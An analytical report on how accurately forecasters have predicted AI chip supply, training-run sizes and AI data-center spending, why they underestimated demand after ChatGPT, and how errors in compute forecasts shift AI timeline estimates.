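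At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 10 million Blackwells would need about 28 gigawatts. Nobody had published a forecast of newly powered data-center space good enough to show whether that much power would be available.

Memory is the lowest of the quantified limits, at about 25 million H100-equivalents. Actual sales were 0.57 times that, so the memory limit was a much worse forecast than the trend extrapolation.

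Most of the error comes from two simplifications. The first is ignoring the delay between packaging and sale, since a chip packaged in late 2025 may not reach a customer until 2026. If the delay is six months, the relevant capacity is about 40,000 wafers a month, and the packaging limit falls to 17.5 million H100-equivalents. The second is ignoring that nearly half of the computing power sold in 2025 came from older or custom chips, which provide less of it per packaging wafer. Using the H100's figure of 29 per wafer for those chips, the limit falls further to 14.7 million, which almost exactly matches the actual total.

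A forecaster in 2024 couldn't have counted on that accuracy, because the product mix comes from Epoch AI's later count. Assuming a lag of three months instead of six would have raised the result by about a fifth. The supply-chain model's accuracy is limited by its least certain input, and it has many more inputs than the trend extrapolation.

### How fast computing power gets cheaper

A third calculation multiplies growth in spending by growth in computing power per dollar. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied 470 GPU models and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, which is growth of 32% a year. Epoch AI uses a growth rate of about 30% a year for AI chips.

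Epoch AI's prices and speeds for individual chips show how uneven this improvement has been.

| Chip | First sold | Price | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | $25,000 | 1.0 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $15,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | $43,000 | 2.5 | $17,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
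| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |

From the H100 to the B200, the price of computing power fell by about 24% a year, which matches the trend of 30% more computing power per dollar a year. The B300 then cost more per unit of peak speed than the B200 because buyers were paying for about 50% more memory.

Computing power per dollar can improve faster across the whole market than it does for any one company's chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, spending on AI chips rose 1.8-fold, from about $29 billion to $51 billion, while computing power rose 2.9-fold. A dollar therefore bought about 60% more computing power, twice the usual improvement of 30%. Over the same period, Nvidia's Blackwell chips were replacing its Hopper chips, and the share of computing power from TPUs and Trainium2 rose from about 20% to 30%. An analyst who had forecast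 spending perfectly and assumed the usual improvement would have predicted that computing power would grow 2.3-fold, about a fifth too low.

### Extrapolations of the largest training run

Most published extrapolations are about the largest training run, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that this number had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. OpenAI didn't forecast that the trend would last, but urged readers to prepare in case it did.

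The table continues the trend from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in OpenAI's data, which took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations in 2017. Epoch AI estimated the sizes of the later runs.

| Date | Trend | Largest known run | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 9 × 10²⁵ | GPT-3, 3 × 10²³ | 1/290 |
| March 2023 | 9 × 10²⁸ | GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ | 1/4,300 |
| July 2025 | 3 × 10³¹ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 1/55,000 |

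Observers disagreed for years about whether the 3.4-month doubling in training compute had ended. A 2021 forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend had stopped around the time OpenAI published it, with less than one doubling from 2018 to 2021. *AI and Compute*, a report from the Georgetown University research center CSET, held that the trend had continued more or less uninterrupted. The forum post was closer to correct. GPT-3 took about twice as many operations to train as AlphaGo Zero, so the increase since 2012 was roughly 600,000-fold in a little under eight years. That is a doubling every 4.8 months on average, and nearly all of the doublings came before 2018.

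The 3.4-month doubling trend was too expensive to last, because it meant growth of about 11.5-fold a year. With chips improving by 30 to 40% a year, developers would have had to spend more than eight times as much each year, and a $10 million training run in 2018 would have become one of more than $300 billion by 2023. But a forecast based on Moore's law would also have been badly wrong, since doubling every two years from AlphaGo Zero gives a training run about 200 times smaller than Grok 4's.

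Epoch AI did much better with a lower rate. In 2024 it estimated that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, with a slowdown among the largest runs around 2018. Extrapolating at that rate from Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out in December 2023 and took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, gives 4.5 to 6.4 × 10²⁶ for July 2025. Grok 4 falls inside that range. A year later, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, when the trend would have given about 2 to 3 × 10²⁷. Developers now disclose so little about training that there may be a larger run that outsiders haven't been able to measure.

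### Ajeya Cotra's budget and price assumptions

In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast training compute by estimating spending and the number of operations a dollar would buy. She assumed that the most expensive training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, both in 2020 dollars. These assumptions imply a largest run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations, compared with 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. The outcome ratio (actual divided by forecast) is 1.25, which is very good for a five-year forecast.

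Two larger errors in Cotra's forecast nearly cancelled. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, or roughly $390 million in 2020 dollars, so her budget was about two and a half times too high. But each dollar bought about three times as many operations as she assumed. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, she spent little time on these inputs compared with her estimate of how much computing power a transformative system would need.

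Her budget was still much more accurate than what superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) predicted. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI had already trained when the tournament closed, cost more than $100 million, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

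Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending would double every two years and the price of compute would halve every two and a half, so the compute used in the largest training run would grow only 1.9-fold a year. Her forecasts for the late 2020s will be too low if training compute keeps growing nearly as fast as it has since 2020.

### Supply-chain forecasts

Few published supply-chain forecasts include a checkable number. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Nvidia planned to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Epoch AI's count for that year, including the upgraded H200, is about 2.7 million, or 1.3 to 1.8 times the plan.

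In early 2025 Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging wafers to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. now estimate about 2 million, or 1.4 to 1.8 times the forecast. They have less confidence in that count than in any of their others, but Amazon's two main campuses alone held about 1.3 million by early January 2026.

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, publishes some of the most detailed estimates in the industry, but many can't be checked for accuracy. Its estimate of Huawei's 2025 production (about 650,000 of the newer 910C chips) is an input to Epoch AI's figure, so comparing the two would be circular. For Trainium, SemiAnalysis published growth rates without totals.

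In March 2024 SemiAnalysis forecast that AI equipment in data centers would need about 40 gigawatts in 2026, not counting cooling. Epoch AI put the chips in its first count, 15 million H100-equivalents, at just over 10 gigawatts. Scaling that up to 43 million H100-equivalents gives nearly 30 gigawatts, and servers and networking could plausibly bring the total to about 40. By this rough check, the forecast looks about right, though uncertainty about the equipment around the chips could move the result by a quarter either way.

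Romeo Dean made the most explicit forecast of the total in April 2025, for the *AI 2027* scenario. He started from a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025, close to the 9.6 million that Epoch AI later counted. He expected chip production to grow by 65% a year and performance per chip by 35%, and the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year to about 100 million by December 2027. On that path, the stock would have been 18 million at the end of 2025 and 34 million in September 2026. The outcomes were 20 to 21 million and, on the estimate above, 43 million, or about 1.1 and 1.3 times the forecast. Dean's total for 2027 will be too low unless growth falls sharply.

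In August 2024, Epoch AI published a supply-side study of how large a training run could be by 2030. It estimated a separate limit for each of four constraints.

| Constraint | Limit in 2030 (operations) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | one campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | text, images, video and audio |
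| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | the time chips take to exchange results |

Epoch AI's "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that developers could spread it over several sites if one campus couldn't supply enough power. That is about 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, so reaching it would require growth of roughly threefold a year from 2025.

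The forecast can't be scored until 2030, but some of its inputs can already be compared with the record. Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 1.1 gigawatts by mid-2026, reaching the bottom of the forecast's range for a single campus four years early. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates from a longer record to a leading system that needs 9 gigawatts in 2030. That is nearly twice the supply-side study's upper figure for one campus, so the two can't both be right about a single site. The wait for grid connections and turbines favors the lower figure, but developers have already found ways around parts of that wait. The data and latency limits are untested because the largest known run is less than a hundredth the size of the lowest of them.

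### The record at one, two and five years

The table puts the forecasts in order of horizon.

| Horizon | Forecast | Method | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Dean, stock at the end of 2025 | supply chain | 1.1 |
| 1 year | Morgan Stanley, Trainium2 in 2025 | supply chain | 1.4–1.8 |
| 1 year | Nvidia's plan, H100s in 2024 | supply chain | 1.3–1.8 |
| 1 year | 2024 growth repeated, sales in 2025 | trend | 0.86 |
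| 1 year | 3.3-fold growth, sales in third quarter of 2026 | trend | about 0.8 |
| 1.5 years | Dean, stock in September 2026 | supply chain | about 1.3 |
| 1.5 years | 4- to 5-fold growth, largest run in July 2025 | trend | 0.8–1.1 |
| 2 years | OpenAI's 2018 trend, largest run | trend | 0.003 |
| 2–3 years | SemiAnalysis, AI power in 2026 | supply chain | about 1 |
| 5 years | OpenAI's 2018 trend, largest run | trend | 0.0002 |
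| 5 years | Cotra, largest run in 2025 | budget × price | 1.25 |

One year ahead, trend extrapolation was slightly more accurate. Its forecasts were 15 to 25% too high, while most of the supply-chain forecasts were too low by a larger percentage. The comparison favors extrapolation, though, because its two one-year forecasts use sales data that nobody had before 2026, while the supply-chain forecasts were made with the information available at the time. Most of the supply-chain forecasts also covered a single product, which is harder to forecast than a total.

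For forecasts about two years ahead, the two methods were equally accurate on total supply and on the recent growth of training runs, but trend extrapolation also missed by a factor of 290 for 2018 to 2020. A supply-chain model can't miss by that much because it starts from existing factories. Its forecasts tend to be too low because analysts count the capacity that suppliers have announced, and suppliers announce more later.

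No supply-chain forecast is old enough to check at five years. Cotra's success and OpenAI's failure suggest that a long extrapolation needs a check on whether anyone would pay for the compute it predicts. OpenAI's trend implied a budget that no company had, while Cotra's forecast started from a budget.

### When the largest run and total supply grow at different rates

The size of a training run depends on how much of the world's computing power one developer uses for it:

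operations = total computing power × share used for the run × time

All the AI chips sold by June 2025 could have performed about 3 × 10²⁸ operations in three months, assuming they ran at a third of the H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Training Grok 4 took about 1.5% of that. A developer with access to every chip could therefore increase the size of the largest training run about 60-fold without any growth in supply.

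OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing capacity has been rising. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its capacity grew 4.4-fold in 2025, while the world's tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025.

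Developers cannot outgrow the world's total computing power indefinitely. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of that total and grow a third faster than it does, so they hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chipmakers and data center builders expand. Sustaining fourfold annual growth at that point would require capital spending to more than double every year, from a level already close to $1 trillion.

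The largest training run can also grow more slowly than total supply. Between 2018 and 2020 it hardly grew, although Nvidia kept selling more data-center chips. Developers can use new chips to serve customers, run experiments or train many medium-sized models, and a company with a popular product has good reason to do so. Total supply can grow 2.5-fold a year while the largest run grows fivefold or not at all. People who forecast AI timelines usually need the size of the largest run, so they have to forecast its share of total supply separately.

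## Why forecasters underestimated AI chip demand after ChatGPT

Forecasts of total AI computing power have missed in both directions, but since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most forecasts of AI chip sales and data-center spending in dollars have been too low. At least six explanations are plausible, and each implies a different pattern of errors, such as misses that shrink over time or appear only at long horizons.

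### Surprise

Perhaps nobody could have known in 2022 that a chatbot would set off a rush for GPUs. If surprise alone explained the underestimates, errors should have fallen to normal levels once analysts saw the new orders, and later forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low.

Forecast errors fell sharply at first, then more slowly. Nvidia's data-center revenue over four years will likely be 6.6 times what analysts forecast in January 2023, but only about twice what they forecast in January 2024. The table, in billions of dollars, covers quarters for which the press reported a consensus both before and after Nvidia gave its guidance. The earlier figure for January 2026 comes from *Complete NVIDIA (NVDA) Q3 Earnings Coverage* (South, 2025).

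| Quarter ended | Consensus before guidance | Consensus after guidance | Outcome | Outcome ÷ earlier consensus | Outcome ÷ later consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 13.5 | 1.89 | 1.20 |
| April 2024 | 22.5 | 24.7 | 26.0 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| January 2026 | about 60 | 66.2 | 68.1 | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| October 2026 | 104.2 | 108.9 | 115.8 | 1.11 | 1.06 |

The consensus before guidance is the better test of the analysts' own judgment. It was still 10 to 14% below the outcome in each of the only three later quarters with published figures. Forecasts of cloud companies' capital spending didn't improve, and spending was about a third above the year-ahead consensus in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

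Forecasters may have faced new surprises each year. AMD, for example, nearly quadrupled its forecast of the server processor market in eight months, mainly because it came to expect that AI agents would need more processors. But after two or three surprises in the same direction, a forecaster has some reason to allow for another.

Demand surprised Nvidia's managers too. Wittenstein (2024) reported in *No one can figure out what Nvidia's revenues are* that they were struggling to predict the company's revenue three months ahead. Surprise therefore explains the forecasting misses of 2023 well but those of 2025 poorly.

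### Slow revision and herding

Finance researchers have often found that analysts revise their forecasts too little. Bouchaud, Krüger and colleagues (2018), in *Sticky Expectations and the Profitability Anomaly*, describe a forecast as a weighted average:

new forecast = (1 − λ) × best current estimate + λ × previous forecast

If λ is zero, the analyst makes full use of new information. The average λ estimated from analysts' forecasts of company profits is 0.16. Analysts with a λ above zero respond to good news with several upward revisions in a row, so one increase predicts another.

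Forecasts of the hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending rose in just this way. The sources count slightly different groups of companies.

| Date | Consensus for 2026 capex |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $314 billion |
| August 2025 | $402 billion |
| October 2025 | $465 billion |
| December 2025 | $527 billion |
| Early 2026 | $667 billion |
| Later in 2026 | about $800 billion |

The first figure is inferred from Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, which put a later consensus of $518 billion 65% above it. The August figure comes from Morningstar, the early 2026 figure from Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, and the others from Goldman Sachs. According to the investment research firm I/O Fund, forecasts for 2025 had also risen, from $253 billion in September 2024 to between $308 billion and $325 billion by mid-2025, but the companies spent $416 billion.

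Analysts' usual tendency to stick to earlier forecasts accounts for only a small part of these errors. If analysts in December 2025 gave a 16% weight to their forecast from the start of the year, then without that weight they would have forecast about $568 billion instead of $527 billion. The companies are on course to spend $720 to $800 billion, depending on the count, so removing the weight would have closed only 15 to 20% of the gap.

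Analysts quickly revise their forecasts for a single quarter. In May 2023, they raised their forecast of Nvidia's quarterly revenue from $7.2 billion to $11.2 billion as soon as the company guided to $11.0 billion. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) shows a burst of new forecasts right after companies' earnings calls, when every analyst has just heard the same message. After Nvidia's calls, the average forecast settles within 3% of the company's guidance.

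Analysts also copy each other. *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* (2009) cites an estimate that about 75% of analysts had a marked tendency to herd, while about 10% did the opposite. It also cites a study of 17 years of profit forecasts, in which analysts' forecasts were much closer to one another than to the actual profits.

The quarterly forecasts of Nvidia's revenue are consistent with herding, in which analysts copy one another, but analysts disagreed widely about later years. In March 2024, Visible Alpha's highest estimate for fiscal 2026 was nearly twice its lowest. Both were too low, so something other than copying must have caused the underestimates.

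### Expecting the usual slowdown

Chip sales have slumped every few years for decades. Forecasters who expected this pattern to repeat would have predicted a slowdown soon after each rise, and their errors would have grown the further ahead they forecast.

In late 2022, forecasters had good reason to expect weak demand. Hutcheson (2022), in *2023 Forecast, When Forecasting fails*, described customers hoarding chips and a market that had gone from tight to saturated by June. He expected 2023 sales to fall 6% for chips and 14% for chipmaking equipment. He was about right on chips, whose sales fell 8%. Nvidia also had too many gaming cards.

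In January 2024, when the boom was already obvious, analysts still expected Nvidia's growth to slow. Their consensus forecast for its data-center revenue totaled $364 billion for fiscal 2024 to 2027. Nvidia earned $47.5 billion of that in fiscal 2024, and in February analysts expected $96 billion for fiscal 2025. That leaves about $220 billion for the last two years, which implies growth of only about 10% a year after fiscal 2025, or perhaps 20% if the January forecast for fiscal 2025 was lower than February's. Data-center revenue grew 68% in fiscal 2026 and should roughly double in fiscal 2027.

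Analysts have made similar assumptions about the cloud companies. They once estimated Alphabet's 2027 capex at $82 billion, less than Alphabet spent in 2025, and have since raised the estimate to $301 billion, according to Tiger Brokers' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, the consensus rises to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030.

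This expectation probably came less from the chip cycle than from a general rule that fast growth fades, since analysts who follow internet companies made the same mistake as those who follow chipmakers. The rule is usually a good one. In *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes*, Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar (2022) studied 63,601 forecasts of company sales. They found that analysts revised too little after moderate news but too much after very large news, and that companies whose forecasts had jumped tended to fall short of them. Their explanation is that a company's growth has a lasting part and a temporary part, and that extreme growth is mostly temporary. An analyst who applied this finding to Nvidia in 2023 would have lowered a forecast that was already too low.

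Forecasters also did not apply their knowledge of the chip cycle consistently. Past shortages have raised memory prices steeply, but the experts at WSTS did not foresee the 2026 price rise, which caused most of their forecast error.

### Incentives to forecast low

Managers may publish forecasts that they expect to beat. If so, results should exceed guidance by a fairly steady margin, and companies should issue higher guidance when they need investors to be optimistic.

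The best evidence comes from Japan, where listed companies have to publish forecasts of sales and profit, and large ones also give the government confidential forecasts of the same figures. *How and Why Do Managers Use Public Forecasts to Guide the Market?* (Charoenwong, Kimura and Kwan, 2020) found that the public forecasts were lower than the confidential ones. The gap was wider where bonuses made up more of managers' pay and where institutional investors held more of the shares. A wider gap also predicted larger positive surprises for analysts, so analysts did not fully correct for it. Companies that were short of money published forecasts higher than their confidential ones.

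American evidence is similar. *A Temporal Analysis of Expectation Management* (Liu and Zhang, 2019) found that the share of companies that met analysts' profit forecasts only after guiding analysts to lower them rose from 5.5% in 1995 to 20.0% in 2014.

Nvidia has exceeded its guidance for fifteen quarters in a row, by about 5% on average since the start of 2025. It also gave an unusually high annual forecast in August 2026, when a high forecast suited it because investors were worried about a bubble and suppliers were deciding whether to expand.

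Some analysts knew that the published estimates were too low. According to Fortune (2024), Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush said the day before Nvidia's November 2024 results that he expected revenue to beat estimates by $2 billion, and it did. Investors knew this too, and Nguyen reported in *Why Nvidia's stock is falling despite a historic earnings beat* that the shares fell more than 4% in February 2026 after another strong quarter.

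A shortfall of 5% a quarter is small, but it can compound. If an analyst extended the growth rate implied by Nvidia's guidance, actual revenue would exceed the forecast by about 22% after four quarters and 48% after eight. These figures are upper limits, because analysts have other information.

Incentives are a poor explanation for forecasts several years out. If analysts had privately expected much more than they published, investors who heard from them should have valued Nvidia more highly. But MBI Deep Dives' *Nvidia Climbing the Wall of Worries* interprets the share price as a sign that investors doubt Nvidia's growth and margins will last as long as the published estimates imply.

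### Treating supply as fixed

Forecasters may also have added up the capacity suppliers had announced and treated the total as the limit on supply. If so, their errors would be small over periods too short to add capacity and large over longer ones. They would also miss price increases, which happen when output can't grow to meet demand.

TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2024 was about two and a half times TrendForce's first forecast, because TSMC ordered more equipment after the forecast. Memory makers could not expand quickly, so prices rose instead.

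Analysts underestimated demand in their forecasts of Nvidia's sales, and a careful count of supply would have raised those forecasts. In May 2023, they expected about half of what Nvidia managed to ship that quarter. For fiscal 2028, they forecast 44% growth, while Nvidia forecast 70% based on what suppliers could deliver. Higher prices don't explain the miss, because Nvidia's price per unit of computing power fell between 2022 and 2024.

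### Leaving out what better AI does to demand

Hardware specialists know about factories and orders but may not consider how many new uses an improved model will create. If that is why they underestimated demand, forecasts based on AI usage should have been higher and more accurate.

In 2018, McKinsey expected more efficient algorithms to hold back memory demand, and investors drew a similar conclusion about chips after DeepSeek's release in January 2025. Both times, developers and cloud companies bought more. In August 2025, Morningstar reported that analysts at the investment bank Roth considered the $402 billion consensus for 2026 conservative, partly because it might understate the computing power that AI would need. That consensus proved too low. Tan (2026) reported in *Goldman Sachs says the AI boom is bigger than investors think* that Goldman's most optimistic scenario of $1.4 trillion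 for 2027 drew on cloud companies' order backlogs and the growing number of tokens, the pieces of text that models process. It is too early to judge that forecast.

Spending on AI chips depends on more than AI's capability. Cloud companies also spend because they fear falling behind rivals, and investors have paid for much of the computing that AI developers use. A forecaster who judged AI's usefulness correctly could therefore still have got the spending wrong. Goldman published a skeptical report about the returns on AI in June 2024, and by May 2026 it considered the consensus forecast for 2027 capex too low. Centric DXB's *The $725 Billion Structural Trap* argues that the two views are compatible, because companies can spend heavily on chips whether or not the spending pays off.

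### What the high forecasters relied on

Goldman's forecast was the best of the high ones. In December 2025 its researchers wrote that hyperscaler capex for 2026 could exceed the $527 billion consensus by as much as $200 billion, reaching $727 billion. Actual spending will probably match that figure or exceed it by up to 10%. The researchers had compared AI with earlier technology booms, in which investment peaked at 1.5% of GDP or more. AI capex was recently at 0.8%, and $700 billion would have matched the telecom boom of the late 1990s.

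However, this was an upper scenario, and Goldman's strategists still expected growth to slow in 2026, which it did not. The comparison with past booms also did not show when spending would peak, and the telecom boom ended in a crash.

Beth Kindig of I/O Fund judged analysts' estimates by their past record. I/O Fund pointed out that analysts had initially expected capex to grow about 30% in 2024, when it grew 62%. Kindig called their first estimates for 2026 "laughably low" and said those for the coming year were still too low. She has been right so far, but her method in effect assumes that analysts will repeat their last error, and it will fail badly when the boom ends.

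Optimists who took their cue from Nvidia did less well. In late 2025, Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management cited Huang's revenue targets to argue that Wall Street was underestimating the company. But according to AllMind AI's *A top tech investor flags 2 reasons Wall Street is underestimating Nvidia*, an automated summary of his views, he suggested only that growth forecasts for 2026 might rise from 39% to 45%. Nvidia's revenue is on course to grow about 96% in fiscal 2027.

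Three examples can't establish a rule, and forecasters who were wrong in either direction get less attention afterwards. Still, the two forecasters who did better both used information from outside the company's guidance.

### Whether the misses are as bad as they look

People study forecasts of Nvidia because it grew so much. Among hundreds of companies, the one that grew most will nearly always have beaten analysts' forecasts, even if analysts as a group are unbiased. In general, analysts usually overestimate profits. *Experts' earning forecasts* found that assuming no change in earnings was slightly more accurate a year ahead than analysts' forecasts, partly because the analysts' forecasts were more biased. Intel's 2024 target for its Gaudi chip was too high, as was TSMC's forecast that its AI revenue would double in 2025. This selection effect matters less for hyperscaler capex, where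 the consensus covers several companies, but the whole sector attracts attention because it boomed.

Errors in revenue forecasts can also overstate how wrong forecasters were about computing power. This happened with the industry's total sales in 2026, when most of the unexpected revenue came from higher memory prices. For AI accelerators in 2025, revenue figures understated the error, because computing power grew faster than spending. A revenue forecast that was somewhat too low would have been further off in H100-equivalents.

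A reasonable forecast can miss by a lot. Suppose that in January 2024 an analyst saw a 25% chance that the boom would continue and bring Nvidia $750 billion over the four years, and a 75% chance that it would fade and bring $240 billion. The average is about $368 billion, almost exactly the actual consensus. Revenue of $750 billion would not show that the analyst's probabilities were wrong. Repeated misses are stronger evidence of bad forecasting, but misses in three years of one boom are much weaker evidence than misses in three separate booms would be.

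### How much each explanation could account for

The error in analysts' January 2023 forecast for Nvidia has three parts. They forecast $113 billion over four years, while growth at the rate of the time would have given $152 billion, so assuming a slowdown made their forecast too low by a factor of about 1.35. After news during 2023, they raised the consensus to $364 billion, a further factor of 2.4. The last factor of about 2.1 arose after everyone knew about the boom. The initial surprise can therefore explain at most the factor of 2.4, which is a little under half of the total miss on a logarithmic scale.

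| Forecast | Outcome ratio | Explanation that fits best | How much it could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, one quarter ahead, 2025 and 2026 | 1.01–1.06 | guidance set low on purpose | nearly all |
| Hyperscaler capex, one year ahead, 2025 and 2026 | 1.38 and 1.33 | expected slowdown | 80–90% |
| Nvidia's data-center revenue, four years ahead, January 2023 | 6.6 | surprise | a little under half |
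| Nvidia's data-center revenue, four years ahead, January 2024 | about 2.1 | expected slowdown and unmodelled demand | most, but not separable |
| Total chip sales in 2026, December 2025 | 1.85 | memory prices when supply was fixed | over 80% |

The capex percentages show how much of each miss analysts would have avoided by repeating the previous year's growth. The 15 to 20% that slow revision could explain overlaps with the effect of the expected slowdown, so the two should not be added together. In 2024, repeating the previous year's growth would have given a worse forecast than the consensus, which suggests that surprise caused that year's miss. Herding doesn't push forecasts up or down by itself, but it helps explain why so few analysts corrected a number that many of them knew was low.

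Analysts assumed that growth in AI chip demand would slow because growth usually does, but it continued, partly because AI became more useful. These two explanations can't be separated because they account for the same growth that forecasts missed. Nobody has measured how much AI's greater usefulness contributed compared with competition between cloud companies or investors' willingness to pay.

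## What hardware expertise adds to forecasts of AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. Many timelines start from computing power, because developers have made their systems more capable partly by using more of it in training. People who know the chip industry can therefore improve a timeline, but only to the extent that errors about chips change the predicted date.

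### How compute enters a timeline

Simple timeline models assume that an ability arrives once a developer can train a system with enough effective compute:

effective compute = computing power in operation × share used for one training run × length of the run × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods have reduced the compute needed for the same result since a base year. If a result took 100 units of compute then and takes 25 now, algorithmic efficiency is 4. The forecaster also estimates a threshold, the compute that the ability would require with the base year's methods. The forecast date is the year in which effective compute passes that threshold.

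Other models, including the one behind the *AI 2027* scenario, focus on the pace of research. More computing power lets a developer run more experiments and more copies of the AI systems that help with them, so algorithms improve faster.

| Input | What a hardware specialist knows | What a machine-learning researcher knows |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in operation | wafers, packaging, memory, power and installation times | little |
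| Useful work per chip | how memory and networking hold chips back | how well software uses the chips |
| Share used for one run or for research | how many chips one network can link | how developers divide their chips |
| Algorithmic efficiency | little | how fast methods have been improving |
| Threshold | little | how performance has risen with compute so far |

Hardware expertise can help forecasters see what chip counts miss. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, which H100-equivalents leave out. A timeline that relies on many AI agents doing research would be too slow if it used only H100-equivalents.

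The share that goes to research is harder for a chip specialist to estimate. Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments, not final training runs. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the compute Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025 is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among its businesses.

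### How far an error in supply moves the date

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it doubles every log 2 ÷ log g years. If chipmakers supply twice as much computing power as the forecaster expected, and nothing else changes, a developer reaches the threshold one doubling time earlier. That is about nine months at 2.5-fold annual growth and two years at 1.41-fold growth.

These figures assume that algorithms do not improve. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, a timeline calculator from May 2023, assumed by default that algorithms improve 1.6- to 4.5-fold a year. The table uses 2.7-fold, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

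| Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly algorithmic improvement | Supply twice the forecast | Threshold 10 times higher | Threshold 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | none | 9 months earlier | 2.5 years later | 7.5 years later |
| 2.5-fold | 2.7-fold | 4 months earlier | 1.2 years later | 3.6 years later |
| 1.41-fold | none | 2 years earlier | 6.6 years later | 20 years later |
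| 1.41-fold | 2.7-fold | 6 months earlier | 1.7 years later | 5.2 years later |

Recent errors in total supply were small on this scale. Romeo Dean's forecast for September 2026 was too low by a factor of about 1.3, which equals three or four months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. The analysts' January 2023 forecast of Nvidia's data-center revenue was too low by a factor of 6.6. Even if that whole error had been in computing power, it would have made a timeline only two years too late.

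Estimates of the threshold differ far more. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report considered several, ranging from about 10²⁴ operations, the computing a human brain does while growing up, to about 10⁴¹, the computing nervous systems did over the whole of evolution. Cotra gave these extremes less weight than the estimates in between, but growth of 2.5-fold a year would take about 43 years to get from one to the other. Even a perfect forecast of chip supply would leave nearly all of that uncertainty.

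An error in the growth rate of compute matters more than an error in its level. If the threshold is 1,000 times today's level and algorithms don't improve, compute reaches it in 7.5 years when growing 2.5-fold a year and in 20 years when growing 1.41-fold a year.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows how much different input forecasts can change a published timeline. The forecasts come from XPT, a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Hadshar entered the tournament's forecasts into Epoch AI's model but did not change its threshold, the training compute that "transformative" AI would need. The model estimates this threshold from scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as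 developers use more compute.

| Source of inputs | Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | Yearly algorithmic improvement | Median arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults | 34–91% | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 2036 |
| Experts | 6–20% | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 2052 |
| Superforecasters | 6–11% | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 2065 |

Growth in spending accounted for most of the 29-year gap between the first and last rows, closely followed by algorithmic progress. If the cost of a $35 million training run grew 11% a year, it would reach about $530 million in 2050, but xAI had already spent an estimated $490 million on Grok 4 by 2025. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cost of the largest known run rose by up to about 70% a year. The forecasters' rates are averages to 2050, so they could still be right if spending soon stops growing.

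Few of the forecasters' reasons concerned hardware. Some noted that Meta and Google were cutting costs, that training budgets had stayed at around $10 million for years, or that developers would run short of training text. A chip engineer would have had no special insight into any of these.

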